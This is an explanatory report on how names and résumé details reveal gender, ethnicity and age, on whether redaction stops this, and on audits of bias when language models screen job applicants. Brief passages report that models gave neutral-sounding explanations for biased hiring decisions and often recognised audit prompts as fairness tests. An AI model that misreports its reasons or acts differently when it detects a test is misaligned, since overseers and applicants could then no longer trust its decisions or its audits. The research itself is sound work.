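Gender is usually the easiest characteristic to infer from a name. Lockhart and colleagues compared several tools' predictions with the self-reported identities of 19,924 people who had written social science articles. Genderize.io was wrong for only 4.6% of them, but its error rate was 3.5 times as high for women as for men. It was wrong for 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. It was also wrong for every non-binary person, because its only labels are male and female.

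For ethnicity, the best of the four tools they tested was wrong for 14% of authors overall. It misclassified fewer than 10% of White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese authors, but 55% to 80% of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern or North African authors. Chinese names, which are among the hardest to classify by gender, are thus among the easiest to classify by ethnicity. Black and White Americans, by contrast, share many names as a result of slavery.

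Errors vary within groups too. The tools recognised Black authors more often if a parent had a PhD than if neither parent had gone to college, but the reverse was true for Indian authors. An employer therefore can't correct the results by assuming one error rate for a whole group.

The table compares the methods more closely, using the voters in Pipal and colleagues' study. It shows the share of each group that a method labelled correctly, which is its sensitivity for that group.

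| Method | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname only | 95.7% | 16.7% | 79.2% | 61.5% |
| Surname and census tract (BISG) | 88.1% | 62.8% | 78.3% | 62.6% |
| Full name (pyethnicity) | 87.7% | 64.1% | 84.8% | 76.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, only voters it labelled | 93.9% | 67.2% | 94.4% | 88.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, all voters | 30.5% | 16.8% | 77.2% | 62.8% |

Using surnames alone, the software labelled 82% of Black voters as White. Adding the neighbourhood nearly quadrupled the share of Black voters it identified correctly, but the share for White voters fell by almost eight percentage points, because some White people who live in mostly Black areas were now misclassified based on their addresses. When Haiku labelled a voter as Black, it was right 96% of the time, but it identified only about one in six Black voters.

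Methods can also fail on names from outside the country whose data they were trained on. Another network trained on US voter files, rethnicity, was right for 74% of the North Carolina voters. When Pipal and colleagues tried it on an international sample of political scientists, its accuracy fell to 56%. A research assistant had assigned the reference labels for that sample after looking up the political scientists' public profiles, so the labels record perceived ethnicity. An employer with many foreign applicants would probably see a similar drop.

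The accuracy of age estimates is harder to compare, because it depends mostly on how many applicants graduated late. For the science and engineering graduates of 2013, an estimate based on graduation date would be roughly right for the 82% who finished by age 26 and too low for the others, sometimes by decades.

### Why a single accuracy figure misleads

Overall accuracy depends on the ethnic mix of the pool. In Pipal and colleagues' sample, which had equal numbers of White, Black and Hispanic voters, surnames alone gave the right answer for 63.5%. The US population is about 61% White, 13% Black, 20% Hispanic and 6% Asian. With those shares and the same accuracy for each group, the overall figure would be 0.61 × 95.7 + 0.13 × 16.7 + 0.20 × 79.2 + 0.06 × 61.5 = 80.1%. It is higher only because more of the pool is White, the group the method labels most accurately.

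A method's overall accuracy can rise while its labels for a minority become less reliable. Suppose a method has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% for group B. In the invented pool of 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, it correctly labels 160 members of B and wrongly labels 40 members of A as B, so 80% of its "B" labels are right. If only 20 of the 1,000 applicants belonged to group B, it would correctly label 16 of them and wrongly label 49 members of A as B. Only about a quarter of its "B" labels would then be right, but its overall accuracy would rise from 92% to about 95%.

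Coarse categories also make a method look more accurate. An estimate of "Asian" counts as correct for a graduate who ticked "Pakistani" on her monitoring form, but it doesn't help an employer compare Pakistani with Indian applicants. Pipal and colleagues left 2,000 voters who were multiracial, American Indian or of another race out of their main accuracy figures because none of the tools could assign those categories. Counting these voters as errors would lower pyethnicity's accuracy from 78.5% to about 71%.

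Someone inferring age may need only a broad category. If the graduate of 2001 is really 60, the guess of 47 is 13 years too low, but it still correctly places her among the workers aged 40 and over whom US law protects from age discrimination. A recruiter who wanted to avoid people over 40 could use the guess to exclude her.

The highest accuracy figures come from leaving out uncertain cases. Haiku was 89% accurate on the voters it labelled, while pyethnicity labelled every voter and was 78.5% accurate. When Pipal and colleagues restricted pyethnicity to the half of voters it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94%. Haiku's accuracy was 45% when unlabelled voters were counted as errors.

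The people left out are rarely a random selection. Haiku gave no label to 75% of Black voters, compared with 18% of Hispanic voters. A common alternative is to keep only names that have a probability above a cut-off, such as 90%, of belonging to one group. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) found that using such cut-offs overestimates the share of White people in US data, because some groups' typical names are more distinctive and pass the cut-off more easily.

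A second method can label the people the first one missed, but their names are still harder to classify. Pyethnicity correctly classified 90% of the voters Haiku had labelled but only 67% of those it hadn't. When the researchers used Haiku's labels where they existed and pyethnicity's for everyone else, the combination was right 78.1% of the time, slightly less often than pyethnicity alone.

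## What stays recoverable after names and gendered words are removed

An employer that doesn't want names to influence its recruiters can redact applications. *Redaction* means removing names and other direct signs of a protected characteristic before anyone assesses an application. Employers may also remove photos, pronouns, dates of birth and gendered words such as "saleswoman". Recruiting from redacted applications is called blind or anonymous hiring.

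The remaining text can still contain proxies. *Leakage* is how well someone can still predict a characteristic from application materials after redaction. Researchers measure it by training a classifier on redacted applications from people whose gender or ethnicity they know, then testing it on other applications. With equal numbers of women and men, an accuracy of 50% means the classifier detected no leakage of gender.

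A classifier can detect gender information left in a redacted text but can't prove that none remains, because a different classifier might still find some. The methods that Parasurama and Sedoc compared recovered very different amounts from the same redacted résumés.

### Hiding a characteristic and removing it

An employer can mask a characteristic, which hides it from readers but keeps it in the record, as Jobindex does in its recruiters' search results. Masking is easy to reverse, which helps when the employer wants to invite someone to an interview. But it only works for readers who see the masked version. If a screening system ranks the original CVs before a recruiter opens the masked ones, the names may already have affected the ranking.

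Removing a characteristic means changing the text so that neither a person nor software can work it out. This is much harder than deleting names and gendered words, and how much has to change depends on the reader. A recruiter who reads one CV at a time is unlikely to notice a slight preference for one word over its synonym, but a classifier that has compared hundreds of CVs can detect it. A recruiter in Singapore would probably guess that someone who plays in a kompang ensemble is Malay, because the kompang is a Malay hand drum. A recruiter in Oslo might learn nothing from it.

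### The case for blind hiring

The argument for blind hiring rests on three assumptions:

- People and software can discriminate only on characteristics they can detect.
- Redaction stops them from detecting those characteristics.
- Redaction removes nothing that a fair decision needs.

If all three are true, redaction prevents discrimination at the stages where the employer uses it. The correspondence experiments make this plausible, because little besides the name differed between the applications. Redaction also doesn't require recruiters to change or even acknowledge their attitudes.

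Of the three assumptions, researchers have most directly tested whether redaction prevents detection. Most of the recent tests use résumés written by language models.

### Wording that reveals gender

To redact their German résumés, which language models had written, Leininger and colleagues deleted the section with personal details, including email addresses and LinkedIn profiles, and removed names everywhere else. They also replaced feminine job titles such as *Beraterin* with the basic form, *Berater*, and merged pairs such as *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman) into a single form. They then trained and tested classifiers 30 times on each model's 1,200 résumés, holding back different profiles for testing each time.

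| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy for gender | AUC for gender | Accuracy for Turkish or German name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (ChatGPT) | 82.5% | 0.900 | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 0.915 | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 0.754 | 50.0% |

Guessing would give 50% in both accuracy columns. To do better on gender, the classifiers needed only about five words on average for GPT-4o-mini's résumés and seven for Gemini's.

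The most useful word for the classifiers was *Fachkraft*, a term for a specialist that Germans often use to avoid choosing between the masculine *Fachmann* and the feminine *Fachfrau*. For all three models, the classifiers associated it with women's names in all 30 runs. The redaction had merged *Fachmann* with *Fachfrau* but left *Fachkraft* unchanged because it has no gendered ending. The models had apparently tended to write *Fachmann* for men and *Fachkraft*, not *Fachfrau*, for women, so the merged form still indicated a man.

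Leininger and colleagues suggest that employers detect and replace such words too. Merging *Fachkraft* with the other two would remove the strongest clue, but weaker ones would remain, and they differ between models. Gemini tended to use *Profi*, while Qwen mentioned sport and used *ergebnisorientiert* (results-oriented) more often for men. An employer would need a separate list for every model its applicants use, and probably for every new version.

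The near-chance results for Turkish and German names may not hold for real applications. The profiles were the same for every name, so only the language model could add signs of ethnicity. It sometimes did, for example by listing Turkish as a mother tongue, but too rarely to help the classifier. Real applicants of Turkish origin may list Turkish among their languages or name a school in Turkey, and the experiment doesn't measure how much those details would reveal.

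### Portrayals that reveal gender

English résumés written by newer and larger models also reveal gender. For *Automating inequality?*, a study published in PNAS in November 2026 and publicised by Bocconi University, researchers had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, or 60 per model and occupation. They assigned each applicant's gender at random (Bot Mutiny, *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*, 2026). After they removed names, pronouns and other direct references, a classifier identified the assigned gender with 81% accuracy. The models included GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to Antipov's Russian news report on the study, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026).

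These résumés differed in how they portrayed the applicants, which matters more to an employer than a choice between synonyms. The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties that seldom lead to promotion. Leininger and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the German résumés, using established lists of words for assertive and cooperative qualities, but found no consistent one. The two studies may differ because of how much information the models had about the applicants. In the PNAS study, the portrayals became more alike when the models received details of education and experience, and the German profiles already contained about 95 answers each.

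A model can also reveal gender through the facts it makes up. *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, in Science News, describes a study in which ChatGPT generated almost 17,300 résumés for each gender, across 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names. ChatGPT made the women younger and less experienced than the men. Removing names and gendered words from these résumés would leave the women's shorter careers in place.

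No applicant wrote these texts, so the 81% measures how consistently the models associate a gender with certain descriptions, not how often an employer could identify the gender of applicants who write their own CVs. It is more relevant to applicants who give a chatbot their name and ask it to write their CV. Leininger and colleagues advise these applicants to leave out their name, which should help as long as the rest of the request doesn't reveal their gender.

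### Real résumés

Parasurama and Sedoc's study is better evidence about people's own writing because it used real résumés. After redaction, their logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.915 for an equally simple classifier on Gemini's German résumés. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the languages, occupations and redaction methods differ. But a language model's résumés would plausibly reveal more about gender than people's own, because one model repeats the same few patterns in every résumé, while 709,000 people write in many different ways. If so, widespread use of chatbots could make redacted applications easier to classify by gender, provided that applicants give the chatbot their names.

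### Languages, hobbies and volunteering

Redaction usually leaves the part of a CV where applicants describe their lives outside work. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied what language models can infer from it. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a suitable résumé, without a name, for each of 100 job adverts from Singapore. They then made 40 copies of each that differed only in an added section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The copies represented men and women from four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian), with five versions for each combination. With the originals, this made 4,100 résumés.

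The researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash to identify the applicants' ethnicity and gender as they removed these details one type at a time. The table gives its F1 scores out of 100, averaged across the groups.

| Details left in the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 47 |
| Languages | 97–99 | 47 |
| Languages and activities | 97–99 | 77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 97–99 | 86 |
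| All four | 97 | 98 |

A single line such as "English, Malay, Jawi" was enough to reveal ethnicity. Gender was inferred from several weak proxies together, such as a robotics club, repair work for a charity and an interest in martial arts.

Deleting only the languages might not hide ethnicity. The researchers always removed languages last, so they never tested the model on the other details alone. The Malay résumés also listed volunteering at a mosque, which would presumably have been a strong clue on its own.

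The scores also depend on the details the researchers chose, which were stereotypes that people in Singapore would recognise. When 32 volunteers saw all four types of detail, they identified the intended groups almost perfectly. Most real applicants have less typical interests, and some list none. The table therefore shows how much this section of a CV *can* reveal, and a typical CV will reveal less.

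### Discrimination without detection

The assumption that people and software discriminate only on what they can detect is nearly true of direct discrimination. A recruiter who doesn't know or suspect that an applicant is a woman can't reject her for being one. The PNAS study supports this for language models, which scored the same résumé differently when only the stated gender changed. Removing the stated gender would have prevented that difference in scores.

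But the wording also affected the scores. A résumé that emphasises helpfulness may score lower for a job where the system gives higher scores for ambition, whether or not it has inferred that the applicant is a woman. Redaction doesn't change this because it leaves the description as it was. It also doesn't change the effect of the rule requiring ten years' unbroken employment, which can be applied without knowing an applicant's gender.

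The combined effect in the PNAS study depended on the occupation. The models scored women about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold no more than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. These differences almost cancelled out across all occupations. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, said in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that a model can therefore seem fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation.

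A small difference in scores can matter when many applicants are close to the pass mark. In a simulation of the first screening stage, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass than men. Whether the four-fifths rule would flag this gap depends on how selective the employer is. If 50% of men pass, 45.2% of women do, and the ratio is 0.90. If only 20% of men pass, 15.2% of women do, and the ratio is 0.76, which is low enough to flag.

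Telling the models to be neutral made little difference, and telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%. An instruction to ignore gender is therefore a poor substitute for deleting it. Deletion would also help with pay, because models that knew the applicant's gender recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In most models, names had a similar effect to explicit labels. In occupations with a large pay gap, five of the six models recommended lower pay for applicants with women's names, while GPT 5.4 tended to recommend higher pay.

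Tan and colleagues' experiment comes closer to blind hiring, because the models never saw a name or a stated gender. The researchers had 18 models score every résumé out of 100, then counted how often each group had at least one résumé with the top score for a job. The qualifications were identical, so every group should have reached 100%. The average was about 30%, and the gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6.3 percentage points. Differences between groups therefore account for little of the shortfall. The models scored equally qualified applicants differently because of details that no advert had asked for.

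The gap between groups was small but followed a consistent pattern. Chinese men did best on average, and Malay and Indian women were near the bottom. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. In a second test, each model chose between a résumé with the added section and the same résumé without it. Chinese men again came first, but Indian and Malay women ranked above men of the same ethnicity.

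An employer could easily miss such a pattern. For example, top-score rates of 33% and 27% differ by about the average gap, but their ratio is 0.82, just above the four-fifths threshold. The experiment doesn't show that the models inferred ethnicity and then acted on it. They may have scored some languages and hobbies higher than others, with the same result for the applicants. Asking the models to explain their decisions first didn't reliably reduce the gaps, which became slightly larger on average.

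In the experiments behind the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, language models' choices depended partly on the order of the candidates, and masking gender and ethnicity in the applications wouldn't fix that. If an employer's software listed candidates alphabetically by the surnames it had masked, the order could favour some ethnic groups. The Manhattan Institute concluded that masking can reduce unfair treatment but that employers still need to monitor the results for each group.

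### What redaction takes away

Words that reveal a characteristic often describe the job as well. An employer hiring a forklift driver or a receptionist needs to see those words, even though both help to predict gender. Parasurama and Sedoc deleted more and more of the words that predicted gender and trained a screening algorithm on what was left. This removed much of the information about gender, but beyond a certain point the algorithm became worse at screening.

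How much an employer can safely delete depends on the vacancy. Listing Tamil as a language reveals an applicant's likely ethnicity in Singapore, but it is also a qualification for a job with Tamil-speaking customers. Tan and colleagues excluded adverts that required a particular language, but they accept that a robotics club may show technical interest that an employer could reasonably value. They doubt this explains their results, because the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. When they varied only the language, the Chinese version won most often in all four models they tested.

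Replacing a revealing detail with a more general one may keep most of the detail's value. A graduate who chaired a women's engineering society would still get credit for leadership if her CV said "chaired a student engineering society". This takes more judgement than deleting every word that appears on a list, and a careless edit could understate her experience.

Redaction can also remove the context that explains a weak point in an application. The clearest evidence is in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), by Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon. The French public employment service offered to anonymise the résumés it sent to hiring firms. Firms could refuse, and the researchers randomly assigned those that agreed to receive either anonymous or ordinary résumés.

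Firms that received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates, the group anonymity was meant to help. This group included people from immigrant families and people living in deprived neighbourhoods. The gap in interview rates between minority and other candidates widened by about ten percentage points.

The researchers gave two explanations. First, the firms had volunteered. Employers that agree to an experiment on discrimination are probably less likely to discriminate than average, and these ones treated minority candidates relatively well when they could see their names, so there was little discrimination for anonymity to prevent. Second, a recruiter who knows a candidate's background may judge a weak point less harshly. A long spell of unemployment is weaker evidence of low ability if other employers may have rejected the candidate because of his name.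 A recruiter reading an anonymous résumé can't make that allowance.

Australian public servants reacted to names in a similar way. In *Going Blind to See More Clearly* (2017), the government's behavioural economics team asked more than 2,000 of them to shortlist invented candidates for a senior post. Participants who could see the names were 2.9% more likely to shortlist women, and 3.2% less likely to shortlist men, than participants who couldn't. Anonymity therefore removed an advantage for women, but the experiment couldn't settle whether that made the decision fairer, because the advantage might have been unfair to men or a justified correction. The participants also knew that nobody would get a job, so they may have been more generous than in real recruitment.

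The effect of redaction thus depends on what recruiters would have done with the information. In the invented pool, recruiters selected 50% of group A and 70 of group B's 200 members, or 35%. Suppose they had rejected 20 qualified members of group B because of their names. Alternatively, suppose they had selected 10 members despite career gaps that they would have held against anyone in group A. Redaction would reverse either decision, with these results if group A's rate stayed at 50%:

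| What recruiters did when they saw names | Group B selected after redaction | Selection rate | Ratio to group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected 20 because of their names | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Excused 10 career gaps | 60 | 30% | 0.60 |
| Both | 80 | 40% | 0.80 |

The ratio was 0.70 before redaction in every case, so an employer can't tell from its selection rates alone whether hiding names will help.

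The French result is also weak evidence about employers that discriminate heavily, since they had good reason to refuse to take part. Blind hiring might do more good where it is compulsory, because it would then apply to those employers.

A Swedish trial had better results. Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans (2012), in *Do Anonymous Job Application Procedures Level the Playing Field?*, compared parts of Gothenburg's city administration that used anonymous applications with parts that didn't. Anonymity increased the chance of an interview for both women and applicants of non-Western origin. The city didn't choose the participating departments at random, so other differences between them and the rest may have contributed, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker than in the French trial.

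Only the women in Gothenburg also received more job offers. Applicants of non-Western origin got more interviews but not more jobs. Interviewers may have discriminated against them after meeting them, or the interviews may have revealed real differences in suitability. Either way, an improvement at one stage can disappear at the next, because the ratios multiply. If redaction raised group B's ratio from 0.70 to 0.90 at the shortlist, a ratio of 0.78 at the interview would bring the overall ratio back to 0.70.

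## When a recoverable characteristic leads to discrimination

Software can often identify women's applications even after redaction, but that doesn't show that anyone treats those women worse. Debates about hiring software often mix up three claims:

- *Predictability*: someone could predict the characteristic from the application materials.
- *Dependence*: the decision would change if the applicant appeared to belong to another group.
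- *Unequal results*: selection rates differ between groups.

A characteristic can be predictable without affecting the decision. Suppose a warehouse interviews every applicant with a forklift licence and no one else. First names reveal most applicants' gender, but a licensed Maria and a licensed Mark both get an interview. If a larger share of the men have licences, men will be selected at a higher rate, even though the decision doesn't depend on gender.

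A decision can also depend on a characteristic without producing unequal selection rates. Suppose 400 of 800 applicants from group A meet an employer's standard, as do 120 of 200 from group B. The recruiter selects all 400 from group A but rejects 20 of the 120 from group B because of their names. Both groups then have a selection rate of 50%, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, even though 20 people lost an interview because of their group.

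A hiring decision that depends on an applicant's gender, ethnicity or age is roughly what the law calls direct discrimination. Unequal results between groups can amount to indirect discrimination if the employer can't justify the rule behind them. The fact that a characteristic can be predicted from an application is not, on its own, either kind of discrimination.

### How to test for dependence

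The usual test for discrimination is a correspondence experiment that changes only the name on an application. A recruiter who received the same CV under two names would probably notice, but researchers can submit each version to a language model in a separate request and compare the results pair by pair.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with 14 models and about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the US. They invented 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether an applicant should get a phone interview.

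The name's effect shows only in pairs where the two applicants got different answers. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White applicant got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black applicant did in 443. The gap in "yes" rates is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If the name made no difference, these 1,396 pairs would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would almost never happen by chance.

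If changing an applicant's name has no effect, the model may not have associated the name with a group. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) checked this by asking models for each applicant's race and gender. The answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases.

If changing the name has an effect, the model may just be unstable. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that models used to rank applicants could react about as strongly to changes unrelated to any group. A good test therefore includes an irrelevant change for comparison.

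The test also covers only the signal that the researchers change. Software that deletes names before scoring would pass any name-swap test but could still react to other signs of gender or ethnicity. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from real applications, and the ratios between groups' selection rates changed little. In the supplement to the later version of their study, a classifier predicted race and gender about as well from the redacted applications as from the originals.

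### Name-swap experiments on language models

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. The résumés were for 20 entry-level jobs, with randomly chosen names, education, experience and skills. Compared with similarly qualified White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

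About 35% of the applicants scored at least 80. If 80 were the pass mark, then compared with White men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass, White women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

An audit by race alone would have missed most of the disadvantage for Black men. Relative to White men, Black applicants averaged (0.38 − 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.04, and White applicants averaged (0.22 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.11. The difference is 0.07 points, about a quarter of the 0.30-point gap between Black and White men.

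The researchers later extended the experiment to five models. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than White men.

Gaebler and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including résumés and interview transcripts. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, and had models rate them from 1 to 5. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reports that the models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. The resulting hiring rates differed by a few percentage points, with the largest differences when only the top rating qualified a candidate. Telling GPT-3.5 to follow official anti-discrimination guidelines did not remove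 the pattern.

GPT-3.5 took part in all three experiments, with conflicting results:

| Study | Task | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Score invented résumés from 0 to 100 | Women favoured | Black women above White men, Black men below them |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate real teaching applications from 1 to 5 | Women favoured | Minorities favoured |
| Gao and colleagues | Answer yes or no for a phone interview | Men favoured by 1.9 points | White applicants favoured by 2.1 points |

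The researchers may have used different versions of the model, but they also gave it different tasks. A finding that "GPT-3.5 favours women" therefore doesn't hold for every use of GPT-3.5 in hiring.

Most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' experiment showed a gap in the opposite direction. Nine of the 13 released since 2024 favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and the other four showed no clear difference. Ten of the 12 newer models that the researchers tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

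Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected for bias and then got better at removing it. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from before 2024, and that model favoured women in the other two experiments. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) also reports a different pattern, in which three models favoured names associated with White people 85% of the time.

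The most recent test found almost no effect. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on each of 12 profiles per field and asked the models to rate, accept or rank the applicants. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

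In hiring, applicants with Black names were 0.2 percentage points less likely to make the shortlist than those with White names, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their ratings were 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale. Further tests ruled out all but a tiny disadvantage in the hiring rankings. The experiment could still have missed small effects, especially in lending and triage, and the researchers didn't check whether the models associated the names with the intended groups.

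### Why the results conflict

One reason is that more realistic prompts can reveal gaps that simple ones don't. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first gave models short hiring prompts with an instruction not to discriminate, and found little bias. They then added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12%. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

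Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their results don't show that the same models would treat groups equally in an employer's own software. Asking a model to explain its decisions doesn't reliably reveal bias, because Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions.

The choice of occupations matters too. In the PNAS study of AI-written résumés, models scored women lower in male-dominated occupations and higher in female-dominated ones. Gaebler and colleagues tested only teaching jobs, so their results may not apply to fields such as engineering. But An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women both in jobs with many women and in jobs with few.

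Different signals of the same group can also produce different results. A college, for example, may suggest academic standing as well as race. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership in an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The models could infer race from this detail and become biased. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), which was not specifically about hiring, changing the type of signal for the same group affected models' responses more than changing the group while keeping the same type of signal. An audit that uses only names may therefore miss how a model responds to a dialect or a college.

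The format of a test can matter as much as the applicant's group. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, candidates gained 0.11 places on average from being listed first. That was about twice the largest effect of any group, although the difference could be due to chance.

Models may also identify a request as a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them identical applications under names from different groups, the models ranked every candidate equally. Asked later what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also gave equal ranks when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove a hidden preference. The researchers therefore combined the names with applications of different quality, and the models described this request as a fairness test only 2% of the time.

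### A hiring tool in use

Name-swap experiments test models, often with prompts that no employer uses. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses real decisions by pymetrics, whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The data covers about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022.

Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database, then recommended applicants who played like the employees. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone without a recommendation.

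The researchers relied on applicants' own statements of their race, which only 40% had given. They did not have applicants' names and did not guess the race of the rest. Among those who stated their race, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the four-fifths threshold. The overall ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants also met the threshold.

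However, 10.6% of the individual positions with enough data had a ratio below 0.80 and a statistically significant gap for Black applicants after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. These positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. The equivalent figures for Asian applicants were 5.3% and 15%.

Combining positions can hide such gaps. Suppose the invented pool's 1,000 applicants had applied for two jobs, with these results:

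| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 1.25 |
| Finance | 240 of 400 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both | 400 of 800 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.90 |

The finance job fails even though the overall ratio passes. An earlier analysis by pymetrics had combined all positions and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law. Bommasani and colleagues warn that official guidance on New York City's compulsory bias audits appears to allow the same pooling.

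They expect their figures to understate the problem, because they had to exclude positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Selective non-response could also distort the ratios in either direction.

The study found unequal results between racial groups but didn't test whether the system's decisions depended on race. The researchers wrote in a summary for general readers, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, that the system "discriminated against their racial group". That claim goes further than their data, which contains no independent measure of whether applicants were suited to the jobs. The gaps would still be enough to start an investigation under US law, and the employer might then have to justify using the games.

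When employers use the same vendor, an applicant can also face the same disadvantage at several of them. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, a higher share than if the decisions had been independent. The software reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them with several employers.

### The Workday lawsuit

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a US company that sells recruitment software. He alleges that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also claims that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

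The court's rulings so far concern whether the case can continue. In July 2024 it accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The lawsuit also includes claims under California law. Workday argued that the state's civil rights laws didn't apply, a position the judge called "odd" for a company based there, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

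*Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (Hill, 2026) covered the ruling on 1 July 2026, when no court had yet decided whether the software discriminates. When a court refuses to dismiss a claim, it decides only that the allegations, if true, would be enough to support it. The court has allowed Mobley to argue disparate impact, which doesn't require him to prove that the software identified his race or age.

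### When the system gets the gender wrong

*Discrimination by perception* is worse treatment because of a characteristic that someone believes the applicant has. For example, an Italian man called Andrea who applies for a job abroad might be rejected because the screening system misclassifies him as a woman and scores women lower. Name-swap experiments also measure reactions to perceived characteristics, since their invented applicants have no actual gender or ethnicity.

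In Britain, Andrea would have a claim. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits treating someone less favourably "because of a protected characteristic", and for sex the characteristic need not be the applicant's own. The Court of Appeal applied this principle to disability in 2019, when it ruled in favour of Lisa Coffey, a police officer whose transfer another force had refused because it believed her hearing loss would leave her unfit for front-line work.

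EU law is less explicit. Its directives prohibit discrimination "on grounds of" sex or ethnic origin but don't mention mistaken beliefs. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice allowed a Bulgarian shopkeeper who wasn't Roma to rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination, because she had suffered from the same measure as her Roma neighbours. This suggests that Andrea's actual gender shouldn't matter, although nobody had mistaken the shopkeeper for Roma. Some national laws are clearer, such as Germany's, which expressly covers characteristics that the person discriminating only assumes.

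In the US, protection against discrimination based on a mistaken perception depends on the characteristic and the court. Federal disability law protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled, but Title VII doesn't mention perception. In 2004 a district court in Tennessee held that Title VII doesn't cover a merely perceived race or national origin, but in 2007 a federal appeals court allowed a claim on behalf of an Indian-born car salesman whose colleagues had harassed him as if he were an Arab.

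Andrea's claim could also fail on a literal reading of *Bostock* (2020), in which the Supreme Court asked whether changing an employee's sex would have changed the employer's decision. If Andrea were a woman with the same name, the system would still have rejected her. But a court could instead consider why he got a low score, which was that the system misidentified him as a woman.

### When a system encodes gender but ignores it

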